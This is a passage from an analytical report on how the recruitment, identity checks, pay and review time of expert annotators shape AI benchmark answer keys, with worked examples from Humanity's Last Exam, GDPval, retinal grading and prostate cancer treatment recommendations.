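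One contractor found Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting. Mercor cancelled her project within days, and her next job was to rate conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. Such changes affect how well experts match questions, because a person who fits one project may be working on a quite different one a week later.

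AI interviews like Katya's are common in this business. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, the interviewing software analyses the technical depth of people's answers as well as their pacing and "ums". Such an interview mostly tests interactional expertise, so Harry Collins might have done well in one about gravitational waves. People who know the work but speak hesitantly, perhaps in a second language, might do badly.

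Bianet also reports Mercor's claim that it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants. A low acceptance rate can mean that the screening is strict, that many unsuitable people apply, or that few projects are available. GDPval's figure of less than 10% is ambiguous for the same reasons.

The companies' documents describe identity checks in much more detail than checks of knowledge. According to Mercor's *ID Verification*, contractors upload a government ID and record a short selfie video through a service called Persona, and they usually repeat this for each new offer. The page describes the background check as a separate process that covers employment and education. Mercor's *Background Check* also promises to verify credentials, but it gives the most detail about criminal records. For finance and legal work, the checks may include sanctions lists and professional disciplinary databases.

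A disciplinary record can show that a regulator has banned a lawyer, but not whether a lawyer in good standing knows tax law. Mercor treats a cleared check as valid for five years. That is reasonable for a degree, which doesn't expire, but a professional licence can lapse in that time.

Handshake AI, which belongs to the student careers network Handshake, also uses Persona, but its *Identity Verification* describes a one-time check before the first project. Its *Troubleshooting Persona identity verification* gives three reasons for the check: confirming who people are, protecting them from impersonation, and meeting the rules for paid work. Those are good reasons, but a project would still need another way to find out whether someone knows a subject such as chemistry, even if the identity check were perfect.

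Outlier assigns each account to a country. Under its *Working Location Policy*, people may have to show a government ID, and they can then work only from that country. Its *Community Guidelines* forbid using a VPN, which disguises an internet connection, to mislead the company about location or identity.

### False names and borrowed accounts

Contractors can lie about who they are and still do good work. Several sources told Forbes that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives of working for the company under stolen identities. Forbes' *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*, a Croatian version of the same story, adds that staff considered the suspected operatives among the best at programming tasks. One source said they worked up to 80 hours a week and delivered exceptionally good code. If so, the data may have been fine even though the client was wrong about who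 produced it. Clients had other reasons to worry, such as what the operatives might have learned about the data that AI companies value most.

The suspicions went back to November 2024. A former employee who was reviewing video interviews saw several people in the background of one candidate's video, all with the same headsets. Another candidate's video showed the same room from a different angle. One early suspect had become a trusted project leader before Mercor's fraud detection confirmed the suspicion and the company dismissed them. According to Forbes, Mercor then tested several identity systems and set up an anti-fraud team. It now works with Persona and claims to have the best detection in the industry.

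Matching a selfie to an ID card confirms someone's identity only if the card is genuine. Fortune (2026) describes a scheme that placed North Korean IT workers in ordinary jobs at more than 100 American companies. The organisers stole the identities of more than 80 Americans and forged California driving licences with the workers' photographs. Each worker's face would have matched the licence, so a checker could have caught the fraud only by noticing that the licence was fake or that the real owner of the name looked different.

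Identity checks also create data that impostors can use. A breach at Mercor appears to have exposed ID documents along with face and voice data, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. The head of Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, said the breach would help criminals impersonate large numbers of people. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his reasoning is sound. Mercor said that the attack had affected thousands of organisations, and that it had acted promptly to contain the breach and hired outside investigators.

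Expert networks, which arrange calls between investors and specialists, have a similar problem. Hoffman (2026), in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, reports that these networks are adding ID checks and asking questions designed to trip up AI avatars. Live questions may help catch a fake face, but they probably won't catch a real person reading out a chatbot's answers.

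A borrowed account can carry a genuine identity and degree that belong to someone other than the person doing the work. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people buy, sell and rent accounts on AI-training platforms. Outlier came up most often, but some accounts were from Prolific, whose degree filters M2-Verify used to find its experts. These filters select accounts, so they don't exclude someone who has rented an account from a qualified holder.

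The trade exists largely because Outlier pays people in rich countries more. An account holder in Europe or North America lets a "tasker" elsewhere do the work, and the two split the pay. When the reporters posed as a Romanian account holder and offered 40% of the earnings, six people in Kenya responded. One of them, who listed maths, chemistry and biology among his skills, said an account holder in Canada was giving him 50%. Another claimed to run a team covering maths, physics and chemistry accounts, and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

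It's hard to tell from this how much expert work strangers do. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and one took $100 from the reporters for an account, then demanded another $50 without handing it over. The reporters also let a man in Kenya start opening an account with a Spanish phone number, but they stopped when Outlier required photo ID, so the test doesn't show whether the account would have passed. The strongest evidence is probably the images one tasker provided to support his claim that he had worked on an Italian account. They showed project names, dates and the Italian IP address he had used to disguise his location.

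AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that account holders did their own work, and Outlier didn't answer directly. A spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that the company monitors behaviour for signs of fraud and promptly investigates suspicious accounts. A student in Germany who worked for Outlier said that the company had started to ban many more people.

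Mercor usually requires a new selfie video for each job, which should make borrowing an account harder than a single check at the start would. The account's owner can still record the video and then hand the computer to someone else.

People inside a marketplace can bypass its screening. Former employees told Forbes that the Mercor manager in charge of the Anthropic account had recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. A former employee told Gazetteer SF that one of the manager's projects required PhD-level computer science, and that his father did most of the work because he was the only computer scientist the manager knew.

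The father may have been competent, but a client who paid for a group of independent experts would have been getting one man's opinions, and any mistakes he made would have affected most of the data. The scheme came to light because contractors had received more money than Mercor had billed to Anthropic, not because anyone found fault with the work. Mercor dismissed the manager and told Forbes that it had recovered the money and that customers had lost nothing. This account leaves open whether anyone else checked the father's work.

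### Answers written by AI

An expert with a real degree can also ask a chatbot to do the work, and a passport check won't reveal this. Monitoring software like Katya's might show someone pasting a finished answer into a form, but it wouldn't record a chatbot used on a separate phone.

AI-written answers are especially damaging in an evaluation because the model being tested may have written part of the answer key. Suppose a test has four-option questions, and experts answer 90% of them correctly and a model 60%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. The model will match a key the experts wrote themselves on about 55% of the questions. If the experts secretly copied 20% of the key from the model, it will match all of those answers, and its score will rise to about 64%.

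A second model that is just as accurate will score about 53% on the same test. It matches the honest answers as often as the first model does, but it matches the copied ones only 41% of the time. The two models will seem 11 or 12 points apart even though they are equally accurate. If both came from the same company and tended to make the same mistakes, both scores would be inflated, and the comparison with other companies' models would be unfair.

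Seeded questions may not catch experts who copy from a chatbot, because copying raises the score if the chatbot is better than the expert at those questions. Asking people to explain a few of their answers in a live conversation would reveal more, as would seeded questions that current models get wrong and good specialists get right. Such questions are hard to find, and the project would have to replace them as models improve.

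DeepFact's labels improved after AI agents challenged them, so using AI doesn't always make an answer key worse. But Huang and colleagues had recorded the experts' judgements beforehand, so they could see which labels changed and test whether the changes were improvements. A project whose experts use a chatbot without disclosing it has no earlier judgements to compare.

Patwardhan and colleagues also used AI openly. OpenAI's models screened each GDPval task for problems, such as a missing file or a job that seemed too simple, and the experts received this feedback. The experts could ignore it, and the models couldn't change the tasks. The risk is smaller than with copied answers, though the models' criteria for a good task could still have influenced which tasks ended up in GDPval.

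### What different kinds of pay reward

How a project pays people affects how carefully they work. Suppose a careful expert spends two hours on a task and passes a later accuracy check 90% of the time, while a hasty one spends one hour and passes 60% of the time. The table shows what each would earn per hour.

| Payment | Careful expert | Hasty expert |
|---|---|---|
| $45 an hour | $45 | $45 |
| $90 a task | $45 | $90 |
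| $90 a task, if it passes the check | $40.50 | $54 |

Hourly pay gives people a reason to work slowly rather than rush, and a client who suspects they are doing so may set a time limit. Bianet describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she and her colleagues then got no pay for tasks that ran over. A rule like that makes hourly pay work more like pay per task, because someone who has almost run out of time does best to submit whatever they have.

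Paying only for accurate work helps less than one might expect, because the hasty expert in the example still earns more per hour. This holds whenever working twice as long less than doubles the chance of passing. The careful expert would earn more in total if experts lost their place on the project after their first failure. On average, the careful expert would be paid for nine tasks before being dropped, earning $810, and the hasty one for one and a half, earning $135.

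The prospect of further work can therefore motivate people more than the payment for any one task, but only if they believe the work will continue. Katya was saving for a deposit on a flat when Mercor cancelled her first project without warning. She took the next job at 45 minutes' notice on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep. People who expect a project to end suddenly have good reason to work as many hours as they can while it lasts, but they won't grade well when they are exhausted.

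DeepFact made full pay depend on accuracy, and its experts still missed many planted errors when working alone. The payment rule may have helped, since there was no flat-pay group for comparison, but it didn't overcome the difficulty of the task. Paying for accuracy also rewards agreement with the answer key, even where the key is wrong. If there is no key and the project pays graders for agreeing with one another, a specialist who reports a problem the others missed will lose money.

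The amount of pay also affects who applies. Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval's experts were well compensated but don't give a rate. They estimated the cost of the work from median US wages, which come to about $54 an hour for the 220 published tasks, and they acknowledge that people this experienced would probably charge more. The advertisement Katya saw offered $45 an hour and up. A partner in a busy law firm has little reason to work for that. Bianet describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates who can't find jobs. Many of them may be excellent, since people lose jobs for many reasons, but a project that wants practitioners who are in demand will probably have to pay a lot more.

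Academics often work for authorship rather than pay. When co-authors do the annotation, as in LMR-Bench, a bad answer reflects on them by name, which gives them a reason to be careful that an anonymous contractor doesn't have. They also have more to lose if the benchmark turns out to be flawed, which could make them slower to look for problems in it. Authorship is usually all or nothing, so it gives someone who has already earned a place on the paper little reason to check the remaining items.

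Prizes, like those Humanity's Last Exam offered for questions, can attract people who would never sign up with a marketplace. But because only winning entries are paid, someone with ten ideas who can't predict which the judges will like may do better to submit all ten quickly than to spend a week making sure one has the right answer.

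## How much time experts are given

Someone with the right background still needs time to check whether an answer is correct. GDPval's graders spent about an hour on each comparison. Humanity's Last Exam had thousands of questions to review, and its organisers expected each one to take a reviewer three to five minutes.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, the company behind Outlier, built Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU. Its 2,500 public questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

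The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The prizes total $500,000, an average of about $38 for each question that reached human reviewers. That is less than the $45 an hour in the advertisement Katya saw, so co-authorship may have mattered more to many contributors.

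Contributors had to try their questions on several leading models before submitting them. They could submit an exact-answer question only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to reviewers. The reviewers had graduate degrees and picked submissions in their own fields. Each question received one to three reviews in the first round. In the second round, the organisers and the most thorough first-round reviewers chose the questions to keep. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, shows about 6,000 candidates left before this final choice.

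Phan and colleagues asked first-round reviewers to check whether each answer was a plausible response. Reviewers could skip this check if they lacked the knowledge or if solving the question would take more than five minutes, but they were free to spend longer. The *Nature* version gives no number of minutes and says only that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full.

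Reviewers also scored questions mostly on how difficult they were and how much revision they needed, and very little on accuracy. A reviewer who doubted the answer could mark the question "unsure", but one who hadn't checked the answer could still call the question great.

### What reviewers can check in five minutes

At three to five minutes per review, and one to three reviews per question, the first round would have taken between 650 and 3,250 hours. Spending an hour on every submission would have taken 13,000 hours. If the organisers had instead chosen the final 2,500 questions first and then spent an hour on each, the check would have taken 2,500 hours, which is within the range for the first round alone. A careful check takes much less time when it comes last, because nobody spends an hour on a question that the project then discards.

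More reviews wouldn't have made up for the short time. If an error in an answer takes an hour to find, three reviewers who each stop after five minutes will miss it, just as one would.

Reviewers probably had many errors to find, because the test against AI models tends to keep questions with wrong answers, as the filter in the chemists' example did. Suppose the 70,000 attempts were all different questions and 3% had wrong answers. If all 2,100 of those got through, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers. The real numbers would be different, since contributors could revise a question and try again. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, also attributes the project's errors to the way it selected questions.

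The organisers did have auditors solve a sample of questions in full, in two rounds before release, and passed any objections between the auditors and the question authors until they agreed. After the first round, the organisers removed or revised other questions with similar problems. The second round produced an estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. Each sample had 300 questions according to Phan and colleagues, but 200 according to the *Nature* version. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way.

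Phan and colleagues describe these auditors as expert reviewers from leading research universities. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, they were students at top universities, so the "expert disagreement rate" largely measures how often students and authors disagreed. A good student with a whole afternoon may well find more errors than a professor with five minutes. But neither account gives the amount of time the auditors had, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference came from time.

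### Why one check found 29% and another 18%

FutureHouse, which makes AI agents that search scientific literature, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and independent experts. Ríos reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure of 29% for the contradicted answers.

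The exam's organisers responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. They used several reviewers and let the question writers reply to objections. If they had counted every question that at least one expert objected to, the rate would have been 25%. The rule for counting objections could therefore account for 7 of the 11 percentage points between the two results.

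How much this rule matters depends on how well reviewers can check the answers, which depends partly on how much time they have. In the following example, 15% of the answers are wrong, and three reviewers judge each answer independently.

| | Hurried reviewers | Reviewers with more time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of objecting to a wrong answer | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of objecting to a right answer | 5% | 2% |
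| Questions disputed by at least one reviewer | 27% | 20% |
| Questions disputed by at least two | 12% | 15% |

When reviewers are hurried, the stricter rule gives an error rate more than twice as high as the majority rule does. Nearly half of the questions the stricter rule flags have correct answers, while the majority rule misses about a fifth of the wrong ones. When reviewers have more time, the two rates are closer, and the majority rule's is almost exactly right. The organisers settled disagreements by discussion rather than a vote, but the 7-point difference between their two figures suggests that their reviewers also found many of the answers hard to check.

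Phan and colleagues give a reason why a single objection may be mistaken. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something essential for confirming the answer, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. The others might have found the paper with a few more hours, or they might never have thought to look. Discussion helps because one person's discovery can change everyone's mind, whereas in a vote that person could lose.

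The remaining 4 points could have several causes. The organisers' review included health questions. Some exam questions rely on contributors' own experiments, and reviewers may not be able to confirm those answers from published work however long they search. Some multiple-choice questions also require only the most plausible option, so a reviewer who looks for a perfect answer may object unfairly.

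Both checks also involved people with an interest in the result. Question authors who replied to objections were defending questions that had earned them co-authorship of the paper and sometimes a prize, and the organisers were defending their benchmark. FutureHouse had a reason to show that its agent could find errors in a famous test. The organisers' process is better at rejecting unfair objections to correct answers, so the true error rate is probably closer to 18% than to 29%. But persistent authors may also have talked reviewers out of some valid objections.

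Time pressure can also skew results in either direction, depending on what happens to answers that experts don't have time to check. During the original review, an unchecked answer could stay in the exam, so a shortage of time let errors through. If auditors instead reject every answer they can't confirm, too little time will make the exam look worse than it is. A project can avoid both problems by recording unfinished checks separately and passing those questions to someone with more time.

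### Time allowed, time paid and time used

Reports often give a number of hours without making clear whether it is the time experts were allowed for each item, the time they were paid for or the time they used. For example, an expert might have a week to grade an essay, be paid for two hours and finish in 40 minutes.

Scores in a timed contest depend on the time limit as well as on who competes. Epoch AI, for example, had teams compete under a time limit on problems from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. If a team of five has four hours for 20 problems, it has an average of one person-hour for each. The team won't solve a problem that takes a specialist two days, and would be sensible to skip it. The score then measures what people can do in an afternoon, which may be far less than they could do in a week.

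The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a study of whether AI can automate freelance work, uses a measure closer to paid time. Its researchers estimated typical times and costs on the freelance marketplace Upwork from the hours worked and dollars earned on 275 jobs completed by 60 freelancers. They compared the times with published figures for GDPval and for HCAST, a set of tasks from the AI evaluation organisation METR. Freelancers' recorded hours may include client calls and revisions, which a controlled test would leave out, so such figures may differ partly because they count different things.

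METR needs to know how long people spend on a task because it describes AI models by the length of task they can complete, measured in the time skilled people take. The difficulty is how to count people who fail. Suppose ten people attempt a task, six finish it in two hours each, and four give up after eight hours each. Those who succeeded took two hours on average, but the six successes took 44 hours of work in total, or more than seven hours each. Two hours is the right figure for someone who already knows how to do the task, but a project that has to hire people without knowing who will succeed should plan for more than seven hours per success.

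Computer logs are an easy way to estimate time used. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that gather information and turn it into documents, used the editing history of reference answers written by its human annotators. Google Drive logged edits about every three minutes, and the average was about three hours a task. Logs like these can miss the reading someone does before typing anything. The researchers also used the same documents to debug their scoring software, so some of the editing may have been unrelated to answering the question.

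They estimated that having one person do each of the 110 tasks would cost $4,950 at $15 an hour, and they did not report a controlled human baseline. At the roughly $54 an hour implied by GDPval's median wages, it would cost about $17,800. Using three professionals per task would cost over $53,000. Costs like these are a strong reason to give experts less time or use fewer of them.

Estimates of the time needed can differ a lot even for the same tasks. For GDPval's 220 public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues give a median completion time of 5 hours. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much valuable work AI systems do for the energy they use, gives a median of 2.34 hours for GDPval and 4 hours for GDPWorks, a new set of 83 tasks that cover 36 more occupations. The data company Snorkel AI created the GDPWorks tasks and added annotations to the GDPval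 ones.

| Tasks | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, first-round review | 3 to 5 minutes | Organisers' estimate |
| GDPval, 220 public tasks | Median 5 hours, mean 9.5 hours | Patwardhan and colleagues' average times per task |
| GDPval, 220 public tasks | Median 2.34 hours | Zeinali and colleagues' time estimates, without AI |
| GDPWorks, 83 tasks | Median 4 hours | Zeinali and colleagues' time estimates, without AI |
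| *The Hard Part Comes After Search* | Mean about 3 hours | Editing history |

It isn't clear why the two GDPval medians differ by a factor of two. Zeinali and colleagues' times cover setting up the task, reading the source files, doing the work and checking it, so no obvious step is missing. Zeinali and colleagues usually call these times "recorded", but describe the medians for GDPval and GDPWorks as estimates of expected effort. People who estimate how long a job should take often forget interruptions and false starts, which may partly explain the difference.

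Both groups of researchers price each task by multiplying the estimated time by a median wage, so halving the time estimate halves the value they assign to the same AI-made spreadsheet.

The mean task time is a better basis for a project's budget than the median. GDPval's public tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours, and the longest ones pull the mean up to 9.5 hours. For all 220 public tasks, the median gives an estimate of 1,100 hours of work, while the mean gives almost 2,100. One task in the full set takes 605 hours on average, or about 15 weeks of full-time work.

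### Permitted tools

Experts can get more done in an hour with a search engine than without one, so a time budget means little unless readers know which tools the experts could use. In Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers told reviewers to discard questions whose answers were on the web, so reviewers could evidently search online. But the first-round instructions don't mention using AI to check answers.

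Zeinali and colleagues compared two groups of experts doing the tasks, one working without AI and the other using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 through the ordinary web chat. The second group's time included writing prompts, waiting for the model and correcting its output. This group still took about 23% less time on average, after weighting each occupation by its economic importance.

The assisted experts also set a harder standard. GLM 5.2, the model with the most valuable output in the study, matched or beat them only about half as often as it matched or beat the unassisted experts. The hours alone would therefore mislead readers, because the assisted experts spent less time but apparently produced better work.

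The comparison has two weaknesses. Different people worked under the two sets of rules, so the assisted group may have been more skilled. The judge was an AI model, which may be biased toward writing that another AI model helped to produce. When human experts reviewed 32 of its decisions, they agreed with 23.

Whether experts should be allowed to use AI depends on what their work is for. If the goal is a human score to compare with a model's, unassisted work is easier to interpret, and it won't go out of date whenever a better assistant comes out. If the goal is to learn whether a model would add anything to a modern office, assisted experts are the fairer comparison. For an answer key, it helps to record the experts' own answers before they see the model's, as DeepFact did.

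### One expert for three hours or three experts for one hour each

A project with three expert-hours for each question could give them all to one person, or hire three people for an hour each and take the majority answer. Suppose the questions have two options, and one expert with three hours is right 85% of the time. If three experts each have probability *p* of being right after an hour and make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least two of them are right is:

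*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

This equals 85% when *p* is about 75.6%. If the two extra hours raise one person's accuracy by more than 9.4 points, from below 75.6% to 85%, the project should hire one person. If the gain is smaller, the project should hire three.

| Accuracy of each expert after one hour | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 65% | 72% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 75% | 84% |
| 80% | 90% |

Someone reviewing an answer key also chooses between two options, accepting the answer or rejecting it. Experts who answer a question with more options are less likely to make the same mistake. If there are four options, mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, and the answer is chosen at random when all three experts disagree, each expert needs to be right only about 72.4% of the time.

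Experts rarely make completely independent mistakes, though, and with only an hour each, all three may stop at the first plausible search result. A simple way to model this is to assume that on some share of the questions, the three experts all give the same answer, so their majority is no more accurate than any one of them. On the rest, they make their mistakes independently.

| Questions on which the three think as one | Accuracy each needs for the majority to reach 85% |
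|---|---|
| None | 75.6% |
| 25% | 77.8% |
| 50% | 80.2% |
| All | 85% |

The accuracy each of the three people needs rises slowly as their thinking overlaps more, so moderate overlap isn't a reason to give up on having three. If each is 80% accurate after an hour's work, together they will match the lone expert's accuracy even when they think identically on nearly half of the questions.

Shared errors do more damage when they are concentrated on certain questions. Suppose 10% of the questions have a misleading answer that everyone accepts after an hour, because the evidence against it takes longer to find. To reach 85% overall, the three experts would each have to be about 86% accurate on the other questions. If 15% of the questions were misleading, they would have to be perfect on the rest. Above 15%, no number of experts with an hour each could match one person who has three hours and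 gets 85% right.

A single expert also loses less time to preparation. The median GDPWorks task comes with six reference files. If it takes 40 minutes to read them, three people with an hour each have 20 minutes left apiece, or one hour in total, while one person with three hours has two hours and 20 minutes left. For a short factual question that takes a minute to read, the difference is only two minutes.

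The project can also save money by paying a third expert only when the first two disagree. If the first two agree on a two-option question, the third can't change the majority, so the final answers stay the same. If each expert is right 75.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the first two disagree on about 37% of the questions, and the average expert time falls from 3 hours a question to about 2.4.

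It could then give the saved time to the third expert, who would have about 2 hours and 40 minutes for each disputed question within the original budget of three hours a question. If that expert is right 84% of the time on these questions, the final answers will be right about 88% of the time, compared with 85% for either of the original plans. The real gain would probably be smaller, because experts tend to disagree about the harder questions.

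Like DeepFact's auditing rounds, this plan sends only disagreements to a further check, so nobody catches a mistake that the first two experts share. A project could use some of the saved time to have the third expert check a random sample of the questions on which the first two agreed. If the third expert often overturns those answers, the first two probably didn't have enough time, or had too much in common.

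All these calculations depend on how much accuracy improves with time, which a project can only guess until it measures it. In a pilot, it could ask experts for an answer after one hour and again after three, on questions with known answers. The pilot would need to be fairly large, because with 100 questions the margin of error for one-hour accuracy is about 8 points, nearly as much as the 9.4 points that decide between the two plans. Experts may also be reluctant to change an answer they have already written down, which would make the extra time look less useful than it is. The project could check for this by having some experts answer only after three hours.

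## How the choice of experts moves the ground truth

When a project replaces one group of experts with another, its answer key can change because one group makes more mistakes or because the two apply different standards. More time or stricter screening can reduce mistakes, but neither will make people agree on a standard.

Suppose two panels each write an answer key for the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and their keys differ on 15. A model matches both keys on 70 of the other 85 questions. On the 15 disputed questions, it matches the first panel's key 12 times and the second panel's 3 times. The same answers score 82% against the first key and 73% against the second.

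The choice of panel can also change which model looks better. Suppose another model matches both panels on 68 of the 85 questions and matches the second panel on 12 of the disputed 15.

| | First panel's key | Second panel's key |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 82% | 73% |
| Second model | 71% | 80% |

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites research finding that rankings in biomedical image analysis competitions changed with the choice of annotators and the way organisers combined their labels. Fifteen disputed questions in 100 isn't unusually many, given that two of GDPval's graders agreed only 71% of the time.

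Two answer keys can also differ a lot and still give a model the same score. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, compared one AI program's decisions about 1,144 spots on breast cancer slides with those of five human readers, who had labelled the slides once without an algorithm's suggestions and once with them. The program agreed with the readers about 55% of the time in both rounds. But in nearly 20% of the 5,188 cases where a reader judged the same spot twice, the program agreed with only one of the reader's two answers. Of these changes, 515 went in one direction and 503 in the other, so they almost cancelled out. Similarly, HealthBench's physicians differed little in overall leniency, as Borgohain and Mariathas found, but often disagreed about particular cases.

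A project can estimate how much disagreement comes from the type of expert by recruiting two panels of each type. If two panels of surgeons differ on 10 of 100 questions, and a panel of surgeons differs from a panel of radiation specialists on 15, specialty probably accounts for only about five of the 15. This comparison doesn't show whether those five are mistakes, but discussion between the panels can help.

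### Photographs of the retina

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs of the eye as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. An early sign is a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that looks like a red dot. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues compared several ways of turning doctors' grades into an answer key for an AI model built at Google.

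Three general ophthalmologists and three retinal specialists graded 1,813 photographs independently. The specialists then went back to every photograph on which they had disagreed and discussed it until they reached a consensus. Krause and colleagues used this adjudicated consensus as the reference standard. The table compares the other sets of grades with it. (The figures for all six doctors follow from the published counts.)

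| Grades | Moderate or worse cases found | Milder or healthy cases correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Each ophthalmologist alone | 75–76% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Each retinal specialist alone | 74–82% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Majority of the retinal specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Majority of all six | 84.8% | 99.5% |
| The final AI model | 97.1% | 92.3% |

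Individually, the specialists found an average of 77% of the moderate or worse cases and the ophthalmologists 75.5%, a very small advantage, especially since the specialists had set the standard themselves. Combining three people's grades made a bigger difference than specialty did, and the discussion then added 25 cases that the specialists' majority had missed. Adding the three ophthalmologists' votes to the specialists' didn't help.

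Discussion changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 photographs, making it more severe on 97 of them. The specialists found at least mild disease in 264 photographs by majority vote and in 335 by consensus. A likely reason is that a specialist who had been outvoted could now point out a microaneurysm the others had missed.

Many of the differences were mistakes rather than the result of different standards. A retinal specialist reviewed 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' majority and the consensus. The most common cause was a missed microaneurysm, which looks like a small dot (36%), followed by artifacts, such as marks from dust on the lens, that were graded as signs of disease (20%).

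Other differences did come from standards. The specialists found that the scale's definitions didn't settle every case, such as whether a photograph with many haemorrhages was moderate or severe. They agreed on more precise definitions during the discussions, and all three said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. An ophthalmologist who competently applied the usual definitions could therefore have scored lower. Of the 193 disagreements, 13% were about the extent of the damage, and some of those probably came from differing standards.

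The specialists also began with different standards for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling in the centre of the retina. The protocol told them to refer a patient if fatty deposits appeared within one disc diameter of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye). Some had been using two disc diameters, and the group corrected this during the discussions. Krause and colleagues had chosen the two-diameter rule for a separate set of photographs, which they used to tune the model. A photograph with deposits only between the two distances would get a different correct answer in each set, however skilled the grader.

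The choice of answer key changed how much the AI model appeared to improve. Krause and colleagues measured its performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model scores a random photograph with the disease higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. These are the results for moderate or worse disease.

| Key | Earlier model | Earlier model with sharper images | Final model |
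|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Specialists' adjudicated consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The final model scored the same against both keys, but its improvement over the earlier model was 0.034 against the vote and 0.044 against the consensus. (The abstract of the journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), puts the starting point at 0.934, which would make the second improvement 0.052.)

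The difference was larger for detecting mild or worse disease. Sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus, but by only about 0.01 against the majority vote. A microaneurysm could be a single pixel or less in the original low-resolution images. The model could detect it in sharper images, but got no credit for doing so if the specialists' majority vote had missed it. A team with only the majority vote might have concluded that sharper images weren't worth the extra computing.

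Both keys came from the same three specialists, so we can't tell from them how well the model would do against another panel. Krause and colleagues recommend comparing different adjudication groups. Specialists don't always grade alike. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* reports that three specialists in Poland, who had no training in grading this kind of image, all agreed on only 385 of 670 eyes.

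### Surgery or radiation

Treatment recommendations are harder to settle by looking more closely. Men with early prostate cancer can often choose between surgery, radiation and active surveillance, which means monitoring the cancer and treating it only if it progresses. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) observe in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* that doctors often recommend the treatment they specialise in. Their study examines what happens when surgeons tell patients this, and doesn't measure how far the specialties' recommendations differ.

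Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Two Specialists, Two Recommendations*, analysed recordings of 108 patients who each saw both a urologist, the surgical specialist, and a radiation oncologist. Doctors could recommend more than one treatment as equally good.

| Treatment recommended | Urologists | Radiation oncologists |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 79% | 57% |
| Radiation | 31% | 68% |
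| Active surveillance | 31% | 35% |

An evaluation could use these recommendations as its answer key and accept any treatment the doctor had ranked first or joint first. A model that recommended surgery to every patient would then score 79% against the urologists' answers and 57% against the radiation oncologists' answers.

The two doctors' recommendations matched for only 33 patients, or 31%, but they disagreed less sharply than this suggests because Delaney and colleagues counted only exact matches. For 23 patients, the radiation oncologist considered surgery and radiation equally appropriate and the urologist recommended something else, usually or always surgery alone. Only 14 patients heard "surgery" from one doctor and "radiation" from the other. How an evaluation scores partial matches would therefore affect its results almost as much as the choice of specialty. Patients also spoke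 with the two doctors separately, so some may have told them different things about what they wanted.

According to Delaney and colleagues, the three options lead to similar lifetime mortality, so a recommendation depends partly on how someone weighs the side effects and the burden of treatment. Specialists may therefore disagree because they apply different standards, but they also disagree about facts. *Specialty bias in treatment recommendations and quality of life* reports that urologists and radiation oncologists each believed their own treatment was better for survival and caused less urinary incontinence. For the same patients, at most one group can be right about each claim.

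Experts seem able to agree on some of the facts and still make different recommendations. *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (2000) reports a 1998 survey in which both specialties reported giving patients similar estimates of the risk of complications. But for one common type of patient, 93% of urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of radiation oncologists considered surgery and radiation equivalent.

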